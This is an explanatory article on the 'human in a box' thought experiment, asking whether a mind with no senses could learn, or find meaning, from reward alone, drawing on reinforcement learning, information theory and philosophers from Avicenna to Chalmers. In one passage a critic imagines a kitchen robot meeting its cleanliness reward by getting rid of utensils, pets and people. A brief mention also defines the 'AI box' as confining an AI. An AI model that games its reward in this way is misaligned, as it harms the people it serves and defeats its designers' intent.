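# The "human in a box": can someone with no experience of the world learn from reward alone?

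## The thought experiment and its versions

The "human in a box" is an informal thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about a person who has never experienced the world. The person receives no light, sound, smell or touch, only signals they have no means of interpreting, and is rewarded for some responses. People use the case to argue that learning needs neither consciousness nor emotion, and that signals can become meaningful through reward alone. Philosophers have imagined minds without senses for about a thousand years. The recent versions mostly come from people thinking about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from text and have no contact with the things it describes.

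### The core case

Suppose a newborn goes straight into a sealed box, where machinery keeps the body alive and blocks every ordinary sensation. Two wires run from outside into the newborn's nervous system. Every few seconds the first wire delivers one of two patterns of pulses, A or B. The occupant can respond with either of two bursts of nerve activity, "left" or "right", which a sensor picks up. The second wire delivers a reward after some responses and nothing after others.

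An operator outside the box has tied all this to the weather, sending in pattern A when it is raining and pattern B when it is dry. An answer of "left" closes the building's skylight and "right" opens it. The operator rewards a closed skylight in the rain and an open one in the dry. At first the occupant guesses and gets about half the answers right. After some thousands of rounds, nearly every answer is right, and a visitor who watched the skylight would conclude that something in the building can tell when it rains. The occupant has never felt rain or seen a skylight, and doesn't know that anything exists outside the box.

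The learning claim is that learning can happen without consciousness or emotion contributing to it. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste salt. A thermostat presumably has no subjective experience. In the scene, the answers improved because rewarded responses became more frequent, and that explanation does not involve feelings.

The meaning claim is that signals that mean nothing at first can come to mean something through reward alone. Pattern A began as noise, but by the end the occupant responds to it much as a caretaker responds to rain. People who agree on every detail of the scene disagree about whether A now means "rain" to the occupant, only "left is rewarded", or still nothing.

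The two claims are independent. Someone who thinks reward works only because it feels good can still hold that pattern A comes to mean rain. It is also consistent to regard learning as pure mechanism and deny that any amount of it produces meaning. The thought experiment gives the learning claim only weak support, because a human occupant probably has feelings, and success at the task alone cannot show that those feelings played no part in the learning.

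The "human in a box" has no agreed founding text, and the scene with the skylight is only one version of it. The nearest match to the name is a reader's comment at The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The commenter imagines a human in a sealed, soundproof black box who can be reached only through black-and-white text on a screen, and suggests that such a person is the upper limit for current language models. That person can evidently read, and receives no reward. The similar-sounding "AI box" is a different idea, about confining an AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world.

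### Reward, prediction and what "reward" refers to

In reinforcement learning, responses become more or less likely depending on the reward that follows them. In the standard description, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a learner in some state chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward signal and a new state. For the occupant of the box, the state is the pattern on the first wire. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing a response to each signal. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab, a psychology research group, add that the feedback is almost always a single number, with high values for relatively good situations and low or negative values as a kind of punishment.

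A very simple learner of this type keeps a score Q for each pairing of a signal with a response, and after each round it updates the score of the pairing it has just tried:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Here r is the reward, 1 or 0, and α is a small step size. If α is 0.1 and Q starts at zero, the score for A with "left" rises to 0.1 after its first reward, then to 0.19 and 0.271, and gradually approaches 1. The score for A with "right" stays at zero. A learner that usually picks the response with the higher score, and occasionally tries the other, ends up closing the skylight in the rain using only four numbers, none of which refers to weather.

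Training a language model starts differently, with a stage called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that it would have given a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. This repeats over more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. A training signal is any quantity that someone uses to adjust a learner, and in pre-training it is the error in the model's prediction.

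An error of this sort gives more guidance than a reward. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, an essay about the brain, illustrates the difference with a teacher marking essays. The comment "That essay was bad" is a reward signal, but adding "next time try using shorter paragraphs" makes it closer to an error signal, since the student now knows how to change their writing.

The word "reward" has three meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about the box. In everyday speech it means a felt pleasure, an experience with positive valence (how good or bad an experience feels). It can also mean a number that the learner observes, as when a player watches a score go up. Or it can mean an adjustment to the learner that the learner need not observe. Marvin Minsky suggests this last use in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. If one part of a mind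 has helped to arouse another, then "reward" is whatever makes it easier for the first part to arouse the second in future.

Mayank Daswani and Leike (2015) formally define a reinforcement learning agent's happiness as the difference between what it gets and what it expected to get, which is the bracket r − Q in the formula above. In the skylight scene, a fully trained occupant receives the maximum reward on every round and expects it, so the bracket is close to zero and the occupant is hardly happy by this definition. The definition may not capture human happiness, but it does show that "the reward was high" and "it felt good" are separate statements.

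The choice among the three senses matters a good deal for the learning claim. If the second wire produces pleasure, feeling is involved from the start, and a defender of the claim has to argue that the pleasure merely accompanies the learning. If it shows the occupant a number, a newborn has no reason to prefer a large number to a small one, so the reward is another signal that has to be interpreted. If it adjusts the connections in the brain directly, the description includes no feeling, but the case may no longer have much to do with how people learn.

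### Three boxes

The versions of the thought experiment differ most in what information reaches the person in the box. They use three types of box, depending on the channel the information comes through. The skylight scene is an example of Box 2.

| Version | What reaches the occupant | What trains the responses | What there is to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Reward and nothing else | Reward | Which responses pay |
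| Box 2 | Symbols that the occupant cannot interpret, and reward | Reward | Which response pays after which symbol |
| Box 3 | A large body of text to predict | Error in predicting the next piece | Which pieces of text follow which |

The step from Box 1 to Box 2 already appears in Turing (1950), the paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game as a test for thinking machines. Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal as one that makes them more likely to recur. He added, "These definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine." This is the third sense of reward, and the proposal is an early statement of something close to the learning claim. Turing had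 taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing did not think reward would be enough, however. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of them given. He therefore wanted additional, "unemotional" channels for giving the pupil orders in a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey, and it would then learn mostly from those orders. He cited Helen Keller, the deafblind American author, as an example of a pupil who managed without the usual senses. Her education worked because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions by some means.

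The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagined a much richer Box 2, "Strange Baby", in 2011. Its occupant is a human baby's brain in nutritive fluid, with a feeding tube and an oxygen supply. Scientists have added a mass of uncommitted neural tissue ten times the size of an ordinary brain and a direct connection to a computer with internet access. They stimulate the brain's reward centre when it does something useful, at first ordering its own nutrient packs and later hiring its own caretakers. They also make it rewarding for the baby to write text that draws long and varied replies in chat groups. The baby earns money through small online tasks, starting from some templates it was given, and eventually becomes a fluent member of the internet community.

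Schwitzgebel concluded that Strange Baby would probably have conscious experiences, some of them as alien to ordinary people as colour is to a blind person. His larger aim was to show that common-sense intuitions about minds fail in strange enough cases, and that nobody is justified in replacing them with any particular alternative. He was not arguing for the learning claim. One reader came close to arguing for it by remarking that the baby does nothing that requires consciousness. Another doubted that a baby raised this way would ever learn to speak without a parent to teach it, and Schwitzgebel allowed that this is an empirical question.

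Strange Baby gets too much other help to test whether reward alone is enough. The scientists nudge its early behaviour in the right direction and supply templates, other people answer its messages, and it can look through public cameras. If it learned what words mean, any of these could be the reason.

Choe and Bhamidipati (2003), in *Learning the Meaning of Neural Spikes Through Sensory-Invariance Driven Action*, simulated a small version of Box 2. They asked how one neuron could learn what another neuron's pulses mean without seeing what caused them, and they invited the reader to imagine being inside the agent, "isolated from the world outside the box". The agent has a small window on an image that contains a line at one of four angles. Filters turn what the window shows into one of four internal signals, and the part of the agent that makes decisions receives only that signal. The agent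 can move the window in eight directions, and its reward depends on whether the signal stays the same after a move.

After up to 500 steps of training on each image, the agent slid its window back and forth along the line. When it received the signal for a 45-degree line, it preferred to move at 45 degrees or in the opposite direction, 225. Choe and Bhamidipati treated the movement that keeps a signal on as the signal's meaning, and concluded that an agent must act to learn it. The occupant under the skylight can't learn this way, because their responses don't change the weather and so don't affect which pattern comes next. Choe and Bhamidipati also conceded that their agent starts with direct knowledge of its own movements, which a newborn in a box might well lack.

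The Box 3 cases replace the operator with a library. In *What Is It Like to Be an LLM?* (2023), the software developer Matt Butcher described a "Dark Box", a sensory deprivation tank in which someone has spent their entire life without seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting or touching anything. A neural link gives the occupant a vast library of text, which they can search and recall almost instantly. After many years, questions begin to arrive over the link. Asked to describe a bird, the occupant remembers the phoenix, the stork that delivers babies and the ostrich, and replies that birds can burst into flame, that they deliver newborn humans and that some have long legs and do not fly. The occupant is then asked to describe only real birds. They have no experience by which to tell real from mythical, so they look for texts that seem to describe real things, and answer that a bird is a winged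 creature covered in feathers.

The Dark Box involves no reward. The occupant answers because the exchange is stimulating, and is corrected only in words. Butcher concluded that such an occupant has no external experience and almost no power to act, and that the best it can do is analyse text and generate more. He wanted to calm people who feared that a language model might pass their data to a dictator. He also warned that the exercise could mislead, because playing the part of a language model is a poor guide to how the model works and doesn't justify calling it conscious.

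Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used a similar box in 2023 for another purpose. "Imagine yourself in a box, trying to predict the next word" of all the text on the internet, he wrote, and he argued that the difficulty of this task does not stop at the level of human intelligence. He gave the example of a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write down a hash followed by the text it came from, but predicting the text from the hash alone would require reversing it. Much of what people write similarly reports results that nobody could have foreseen, so a perfect predictor would need to be far more capable than the writers.

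Critics replied that the difficulty of a task shows little about what a learner will get out of it. One compared the task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games without doing so. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to any box, because an actual occupant may learn something very different from what the signals would reward in an ideal learner. In any case, Yudkowsky's argument concerns how capable a predictor could become, and leaves open whether the words mean anything to it.

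Other well-known cases use a similar set-up to attack the meaning claim. One is John Searle's Chinese room, in which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, a person answers questions in Chinese from a rule book and understands nothing. In another, an octopus taps a conversation between two people and then poses as one of them. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) disputes the octopus case.

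### Who is in the box

The occupant's prior experience matters as much as the channel. The occupant may be a newborn or an adult who already has concepts, and several of these cases do not clearly distinguish between the two.

The oldest version involves an adult. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into being all at once, fully formed and floating in the air (quoted in translation in Chalmers (2024), *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). Something veils his sight, no current of air brushes him, and his limbs do not touch one another. Avicenna held that this man would affirm that he exists while affirming nothing about his limbs or any external thing. On a common reading, Avicenna was arguing that the self is distinct from the body. The floating man receives no signals or rewards and learns nothing. As Chalmers points out, he has working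 eyes that he happens not to be using. He must also have had from the start whatever ideas he needs for the thought "I exist".

At the start of the *Traité des sensations* (1754), the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac tells readers to put themselves exactly in the place of a statue that he will bring to life one sense at a time. He writes that the statue, when limited to smell, can know only odours and can form no idea of shape, extension or anything outside itself. Touch comes last. According to New Advent, a Catholic reference site, the statue has until then been mere odour, taste and colour, and it begins to distinguish itself from a world only when it meets the resistance of solid things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Condillac says he wanted to prove that a sufficiently rich array of sensations is all anyone needs to acquire every piece of human knowledge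 and every human ability.

Condillac's statue starts with no experience, and he thinks feeling plays a large part in how it learns. The statue compares past and present sensations by how pleasant they are. This comparison gives rise to desire, which leads the statue to use its memory and imagination. Of the earlier versions of the thought experiment, the statue is the most like the modern box, and if Condillac's theory is right, the learning claim is false.

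The modern Box 3 cases are less strict about excluding prior experience. Yudkowsky addresses "yourself", an adult who can read. Butcher's occupant has supposedly lived in the tank since birth, but understands the library from the first page, gets bored or interested, and knows what a question is. Nobody has explained how a person without any experience learned to read, which is what the meaning claim has to explain. An adult in Box 2 would also benefit from prior experience. They would soon guess that the patterns are a code, that somebody is sending them and that the rewards mark right answers, and could start forming hypotheses about what A and B stand for. If the adult succeeded, it would show how well people decipher codes, but very little about whether reward can produce meaning where there was none.

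Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, defines a "pure thinker" as a being that can think but has never been able to sense, and a "pure thinker/talker" as one that can also take in and produce language through a digital channel, without hearing or seeing it. The thinker/talker is close to the occupant of Box 3. Chalmers argues that both beings are possible in principle, though neither could fully grasp a concept such as red. But he knows of no human who has lived from birth without any working sense, bodily senses included, and thinks it very likely that such a human would never develop the ability to think. If he is right, no human could do what the strict newborn version describes, however well the operator chose the rewards.

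## What a learner can get from reward alone

There is a limit to what anyone could learn from the signals in the box, whatever those signals come to mean. For the simpler boxes, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate it. The limit depends much more on what else the person receives with the reward than on the reward itself.

### Actions, observations and rewards

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, set out the usual formal picture. A learner, which they call the agent, sends actions to its environment. The environment answers with a perception, which has two parts: an observation and a reward, the reward being a number from 0 to 1. If the observations are temperatures, the possible perceptions might be (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). The two sides take turns, which produces a history:

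o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

Here o is an observation, r is a reward, and a is an action. Given the whole history, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the environment assigns a probability to each possible next pair of observation and reward. For the occupant under the skylight, o is pattern A or B, a is "left" or "right", and r is what arrives on the second wire.

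Reward has its own channel because an agent needs a goal. Legg and Hutter consider building the goal in, which would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words, which would not work even with a dog or a cat. They settle on a signal that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and define the agent's goal as getting as much of that signal as possible. The learner observes this reward as a number, but the formal agent, unlike a newborn, prefers larger numbers by definition. One of the two incoming signals therefore has a fixed significance from the start, so the meaning claim can only be about the other.

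Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* uses nearly the same definition and asks whether people fit it. On one reading, a person would fit it if they spent eternity in a totally isolated room, choosing actions in response to observations and rewards on a screen. This is Box 2 with an adult inside. Alexander adds that newborn babies should not count as agents. The mathematics describes a learner that can already act, remember and respond to reward, and a newborn in a box may not be able to do all three.

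### Box 1: reward and nothing else

With the observation channel empty, the occupant has only their own past responses to go on, and what those responses paid. Suppose they try "left" and "right" ten times each. Left pays 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, which comes to 15. Right pays 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 2, which comes to 34. A running total for each response is all the memory they need:

new total = old total + r

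From then on the occupant picks the response with the larger total, or tosses a coin if the totals are equal, and is right every time.

This rule has an obvious defect. If right stopped paying altogether, its total would stay at 34 and the occupant would go on choosing it for ever. Averages work better:

new average = old average + (r − old average) / n

where n counts how often the occupant has tried that response. This is the update rule for Q with 1/n in place of the fixed step size α. The averages start at 1.5 and 3.4, and if right stops paying, its average falls below 1.5 after 13 empty tries and the occupant switches.

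Legg and Hutter work through their own version of Box 1. The actions are 0 and 1, the only observation is an empty string, and the reward always equals the action just taken, so the best policy is to choose 1 every time. They compare two worse policies. One chooses at random throughout, and the other chooses 0 for a hundred rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, then at random. The random policy is ahead at round 100 and far behind at round 5,000, and in the limit the two do equally well. Which is better depends on how much a late reward is worth compared with an early one. This is usually set by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every round of delay. The random policy comes out far ahead when γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.999 it scores 0.5 and the other policy scores about 0.9, on a scale where perfect play scores 1.

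So the occupant of Box 1 can learn which response earns the most reward, and if the reward for each response doesn't depend on what came before, there is nothing else to learn. If the first wire in the skylight example is disconnected, the occupant receives only rewards, but can still do well by repeating any answer that has just earned a reward and changing any answer that has not. Rain lasts for minutes or hours and a round takes seconds, so a reward for "left" is good evidence that it was raining a moment ago and still is. The occupant makes one mistake each time the weather changes and no others. The formal policy allows for this because it takes past rewards as input, and a reward that depends on the state of the world is also an observation of it.

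### Box 2: four signals and four levers

The occupant now has four possible signals, W, X, Y and Z, and four levers. After each signal, exactly one lever gives a reward. A policy assigns one lever to each signal, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 policies. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of 256 equally likely policies takes 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256.

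An occupant who remembers failures can rule out wrong levers one by one. The paying lever is equally likely to turn up on the first, second, third or fourth try, so the first reward takes 2.5 tries on average, and all four signals take about 10. (Someone who forgot each failure and guessed afresh would need 4 tries per signal, or 16.) If the occupant always works from lever 1 upwards, the record might end up like this:

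| Signal | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Lever 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | nothing | nothing | reward | untried |
| X | reward | untried | untried | untried |
| Y | nothing | nothing | nothing | reward |
| Z | nothing | reward | untried | untried |

The 10 tries provide the 8 bits. On the first try, the chance of reward is one in four, and the result carries 0.81 bits on average. A second try, which happens three times in four, carries 0.92 bits, and a third, which happens half the time, carries exactly 1. A fourth try carries no information because only one lever is left. Weighted by how often each try happens, these amounts add up to 2 bits per signal, or 8 bits for the four signals.

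The occupant has learned four rules of the form "after W, lever 3 gives a reward", plus six facts about levers that give no reward. They have not learned what makes the signals arrive, whether W has anything in common with X, or what to do about a fifth signal. The table would be identical if W stood for rain, a rise in the price of copper, or the operator's coin landing heads. People who disagree about the meaning claim can all accept this description.

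The occupant would learn faster knowing beforehand that no lever is rewarded for two different signals. Only 24 policies would remain, and settling the signals one after another would take about 7 tries instead of 10. In *Leveraged Learning*, Chernowitz (2026) studies this effect with an imaginary learner called Werner, who faces two questions with two possible answers each. There are therefore four possible patterns, the same as the number of policies in the skylight scene. If Werner considers all four equally likely, each answer gives him one bit and settles one question. If he knows that the two answers differ, the first answer still gives him one bit but settles both questions, because he can deduce the second. Chernowitz calls the ratio of uncertainty removed to information received "leverage", and here it is 2. Werner started with only two possible patterns, which is one bit of uncertainty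 about the pattern as a whole, but that uncertainty affected two separate predictions.

An occupant who already has the right expectations can therefore learn a good deal from very few rewards, but those expectations must have come from something other than the rewards that confirm them.

### How much a yes or no can carry

Writing a sentence involves far more possibilities than choosing among four levers. Suppose the operator wants a particular sentence of ten tokens (the pieces of text that language models work with) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and rewards only the exact sentence. The learner has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences to choose from. If it had made a billion guesses a second from the Big Bang until today, it would have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of having earned a single reward. Until it earns one, every attempt gets the same result, so the learner has no basis for improving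 its guesses.

The same sentence is much easier to find if the operator changes only the timing of the rewards, giving one for each token as the learner gets it right. Ruling out wrong tokens one at a time takes about 25,000 tries per token, or 250,000 for the sentence, which is tedious but possible.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a yes/no reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

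A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit on average, when the learner has a one in two chance of being right. At one chance in a hundred it carries 0.08 bits, and at one in 50,000 about 0.0003. Showing the learner the right token carries up to log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, if the learner has no idea which token is coming. That is about 45,000 times as much as the verdict carries at one chance in 50,000. Real text is partly predictable, so the usual amount is lower, but showing ten tokens can still convey up to 156 bits, while a verdict on the whole sentence conveys at most 1. This is the large advantage of Box 3 over Box 2, and it quantifies Turing's point about pupils taught only by reward and punishment.

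Recent work on training language models counts information in the same way. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a model makes k attempts at a problem and receives a right-or-wrong mark for each, the useful information is k times the entropy of the mark, and so at most k bits. *SRPO* (2026) states that a reward at the end of an episode provides at most a constant number of bits, however long the episode, while token-by-token feedback provides an amount that grows with every token. It also cites savings of 10 to 100 times in training steps for methods with the denser feedback. That range deserves some caution because the paper promotes such a method, but the limit on information from reward follows from arithmetic.

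Choosing between learners is also feedback, and the information it can convey is limited too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) contains a short proof that picking one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the standard used to pick it. If an operator raised eight occupants on random rewards and kept the one who happened to work the skylight best, the choice would contribute at most 3 bits. The paper notes that even so few bits can accompany a large difference in score.

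Reward can change behaviour a lot even when it carries few bits of information. Morris and colleagues argue that reward is a cleaner signal than a worked solution, because anything that regularly goes with reward matters. A worked solution carries far more information, they argue, but the learner cannot tell which of its features matter. They used reward to adjust only 13 numbers in a language model, which raised its score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. This was presumably possible because the model already had most of what it needed. For someone who knows nothing yet, the relevant figure is the small amount of information an attempt yields when success is unlikely.

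### Which response earned it?

When a reward comes late, the learner also has to work out which of many earlier responses earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from other methods in that nobody shows the learner the correct action, and the reward may be delayed, sparse, noisy or incomplete. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) similarly contrasts the error in a prediction, which is immediate and belongs to one decision, with a reward for the final outcome, which gives no feedback on the individual steps. Designers then have to supply that feedback by scoring the steps too.

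Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, gives the example of a researcher who wants a humanoid robot to fetch coffee in an office and gives it a large reward for arriving with the cup. Until it first succeeds, the robot has no guidance, and it may spend a long time attempting handstands. The researcher therefore adds rewards for picking up the cup, standing, walking, finding the way down the hall and not spilling. By the end, the researcher, rather than the robot, has worked out most of the solution, and will have to discard much of that work if the robot is to mow lawns instead. A robot with 53 joints, each with just five positions, also has about 10³⁷ possible postures to explore, not counting the states of the office.

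The skylight scene in Box 2 has none of these problems. Each answer gets its own reward within seconds, one of only two responses is right, and the operator has already turned the sky into two clean patterns, so the occupant only has to learn how to respond to them. This preprocessing matters most for Burfoot's main argument. He observes that a learner given the signal "tiger" can easily find out that running away is rewarded, but the same tiger as ten million pixels is nearly useless to it.

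### The rabbit and the poison leaf

Burfoot argues that reward cannot train perception, using the example of a rabbit called Pedro. Pedro has spent his life eating leaves, all of them harmless. He is observant and knows a great deal about their shapes, edges and veins, though this knowledge has never affected what he eats. One day he eats an unfamiliar leaf, hook-shaped, with a wavy edge and veins running lengthwise, and it nearly kills him. When he recovers, every bush looks dangerous. He has to keep eating leaves, but a second mistake could kill him. Then he remembers the leaf's unusual combination of features, realises he would recognise it again, and goes back to grazing.

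Pedro can learn from one bad experience only because he could already tell that leaf from the rest. Until that day, he needed to see only a "thin green thing on a bush" to eat well. None of his rewards had depended on the shape of a leaf, so reward could not have trained him to see it. Burfoot concludes that something else did, and he proposes prediction. An animal receives a vast stream of sensory data and very little reward. Most of life is what Burfoot calls a "hedonic plateau", where the reward hardly varies and so the animal can learn almost nothing from it. A learner that tries to predict its sensory data can learn at every moment.

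Burfoot proposes that the brain contains two learning systems. An "oracular" system learns to predict what will happen next, including what would follow from each possible action, and develops concepts such as objects and space in the process. A much simpler "executive" system learns from reward. It generates possible plans, uses the oracular system to predict how much reward each would bring, and carries out the best. Prediction also lets an animal avoid a cliff it has never fallen off, whereas standard reward learners, he says, have to visit a bad state at least once before they can learn to avoid it.

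The argument seems sound about what reward did not teach Pedro, but it does not show that he learned to see leaves by predicting them. He could have been born with eyes and a brain that register shape, just as a camera records the edge of a leaf without training. This possibility doesn't help the person in the box, because either way the ability to tell the signals apart comes from something other than reward. Evolution also could not have prepared a newborn for the signals in the box, as it could have for leaves.

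### "Reward is enough" and its critics

The best-known defence of the opposite view came ten years later from researchers associated with the AI company DeepMind. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose places to hide them, remember those places and mislead rivals. The squirrel needs no separate goal for perception or memory, because getting food requires both. They suggest that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would likewise need to understand utensils and even persuade young children to make less mess.

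Their best real example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. It came up with new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, without anyone rewarding either. As in the hopeless case of the ten-token sentence, a single reward followed a long series of choices, but AlphaZero's odds were much better. It learned by playing against itself, so each side could expect to win about half its games, and at even odds a yes/no result carries nearly one bit of information. Every game also produced a result, however badly it was played. A learner whose operator waits for one exact sentence has no such evenly matched opponent.

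Silver and colleagues in effect answer Burfoot's kind of argument by pointing out that perception helps animals gain reward. Animals need to tell healthy food from poisonous food, and the danger of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is about to swim. This explains why a reward-maximiser would need to see well, but not how Pedro could have learned to see a difference that had never affected his reward. Silver and colleagues do allow for an answer, because they say that a learner may pursue reward indirectly, through subgoals such as learning good representations or a model of the world. Prediction, as in Burfoot's system, would be one such subgoal. The two views are then compatible, because reward can be the ultimate goal of all the learning even if most of the learning comes from other training signals. But on that reading, "reward is enough" gives little support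 to the claim that someone in a box could learn from reward alone.

The examples given by Silver and colleagues suggest that a learner's abilities depend more on its environment than on its reward. They remark that the squirrel would develop much the same abilities if it maximised survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain. AlphaZero's method, however, acquired different abilities when it moved from Go to chess, with the same reward for winning. Without its senses, but still hungry, the squirrel would be in Box 1, where it could learn that some movements are followed by less hunger but nothing about nuts. This is consistent with Silver and colleagues' conjecture, which is explicitly about rich environments, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, offers "Interaction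 + Goals are enough" as perhaps a better title. "Interaction" includes acting on the environment as well as observing it. The squirrel's movements change what it sees next, but the occupant's answers don't affect the weather.

In the main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that reward can drive intelligence but deny that a reward expressed as a single number is always enough. They grant that it is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for some kind of language, since reward-maximising programs have developed simple languages of their own. They dispute that it can account for the full range of human language, for social intelligence or for generalisation to new tasks, and they think perception also involves trade-offs that one number may not capture.

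Part of their case is mathematical. Weighted sums of goals, which Silver and colleagues say a single reward can represent, cannot find every sensible compromise. Suppose an animal can have 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 of each. If food gets any weight between 0 and 1 and water gets the rest, one of the lopsided options always scores at least 5, while the balanced one scores 4. An animal that needed both but chose by this score would always choose wrongly. An operator could instead base the reward on whichever supply was lower. That reward is still a single number, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of single rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences, such as a strict order of priorities, cannot be represented by a single number.

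Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals applies more directly to the box. Suppose the operator buys plants for the room and now wants the skylight open when it rains. An occupant with a single reward would find that answers that were once rewarded no longer are, and would have to start again. An occupant who had received separate rewards for a dry floor and for watered plants would already know which answers served each purpose and could switch immediately. Real animals seem closer to the second case. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the body monitors salt alone through taste, signals from the gut and a measure of concentration in the blood. This suggests that a single reward wire is a poor copy of what a living newborn has, though it doesn't count against learning from reward as such.

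Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, goes further and criticises the kitchen robot example. The surest way to maximise cleanliness, he writes, would be to get rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, so that knowledge comes from a person, not from the reward. Glukhov also regards the whole thesis as a revival of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. The complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) is that the thesis is too vague to mean much and rests on repeated assertion. The charge of vagueness has some merit, because if "reward" may include anything a designer writes into it, and the learner may use any subgoal, it is hard to say what would count as reward not being enough.

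### What an ideal reasoner could do with very little

The limits so far apply only to how much information comes in. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* argues that a sufficiently clever occupant could make far more of that information than people expect. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, one star a second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Each change amounts to one bit. The people of this Earth, who have an average IQ of 140, soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the message roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, as the rows of a picture would. The stars stop changing after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. Years of work leave two rival theories, one of which is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives ten years later, its first 128 bits are enough to favour that theory. The recipients go on to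 work out much of the physics of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the senders.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks humans come nowhere near that limit. He claims that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. Nobody can test that directly, and a story whose puzzle has a solution is weak evidence that real puzzles have one. The mathematics does imply the narrower point that a low-bandwidth channel does not by itself limit a learner to minor conclusions, and Werner's deduction is a small example.

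Applied to the skylight, the story suggests that the first wire carries much more information than the occupant's training uses. If a pattern arrives every five seconds, the occupant receives 6.3 million signals a year, more than the aliens' first grid. Most of them repeat the one before and so add almost nothing. If the weather changes four times a day, recording the times of the changes takes about 56 bits a day, or 20,000 a year. Even so, an ideal reasoner could learn that the patterns come in spells, how long the spells tend to last and perhaps, after several years, that they follow a cycle about 6.3 million signals long. It could learn all this with the second wire disconnected, because none of it depends on reward.

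The recipients in the story are like the adult in the box. They have mathematics, telescopes and one another, and they guess at once that they are looking at a message. The ideal reasoner starts with even more. Yudkowsky's standard for it is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and would need infinite computing power to run. Such a reasoner never has to acquire the idea of an object or a cause, because its hypotheses already include every idea it could need, and it only has to use the data to select among them. A newborn starts with neither the mathematics nor the list of hypotheses, and whatever its brain has instead did not come from the operator's rewards.

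## Does learning need consciousness or feeling?

The usual view is that a reinforcement learning program learns from a numerical reward without caring about it. People new to the subject often ask why a program would care about a number, because familiar rewards and punishments depend on feeling. A biscuit works on a dog because the dog enjoys biscuits, and a fine works on a driver because losing money hurts.

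### Reward that nobody enjoys

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes a sample program from PyBrain, a machine-learning library, as if it were an animal experiment. A scientist puts a small creature in a box with a pole standing on top of it. When the pole starts to tip, the scientist punishes the creature slightly until it moves to right the pole. Eventually the pole tips too far to save, and the creature gets a punishment much larger than all the earlier ones combined. Doing this to an animal would be an outrage, but the creature in the program is a rectangle and the punishments are numbers. It receives 0 when the pole is almost upright, −1 when it leans, and −1,000 when it has fallen too far.

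On the deflationary account of reward, a description of the program's arithmetic is complete. "Reward" names a quantity that changes later behaviour. The program updates Q and picks the response with the higher score, and both steps give the same result whether or not anyone feels anything. The instruction to pick the higher score does the job that wanting seems to do in a dog. If a programmer changed "higher" to "lower", the program would favour the smallest rewards just as persistently, and nobody would think it had come to want them.

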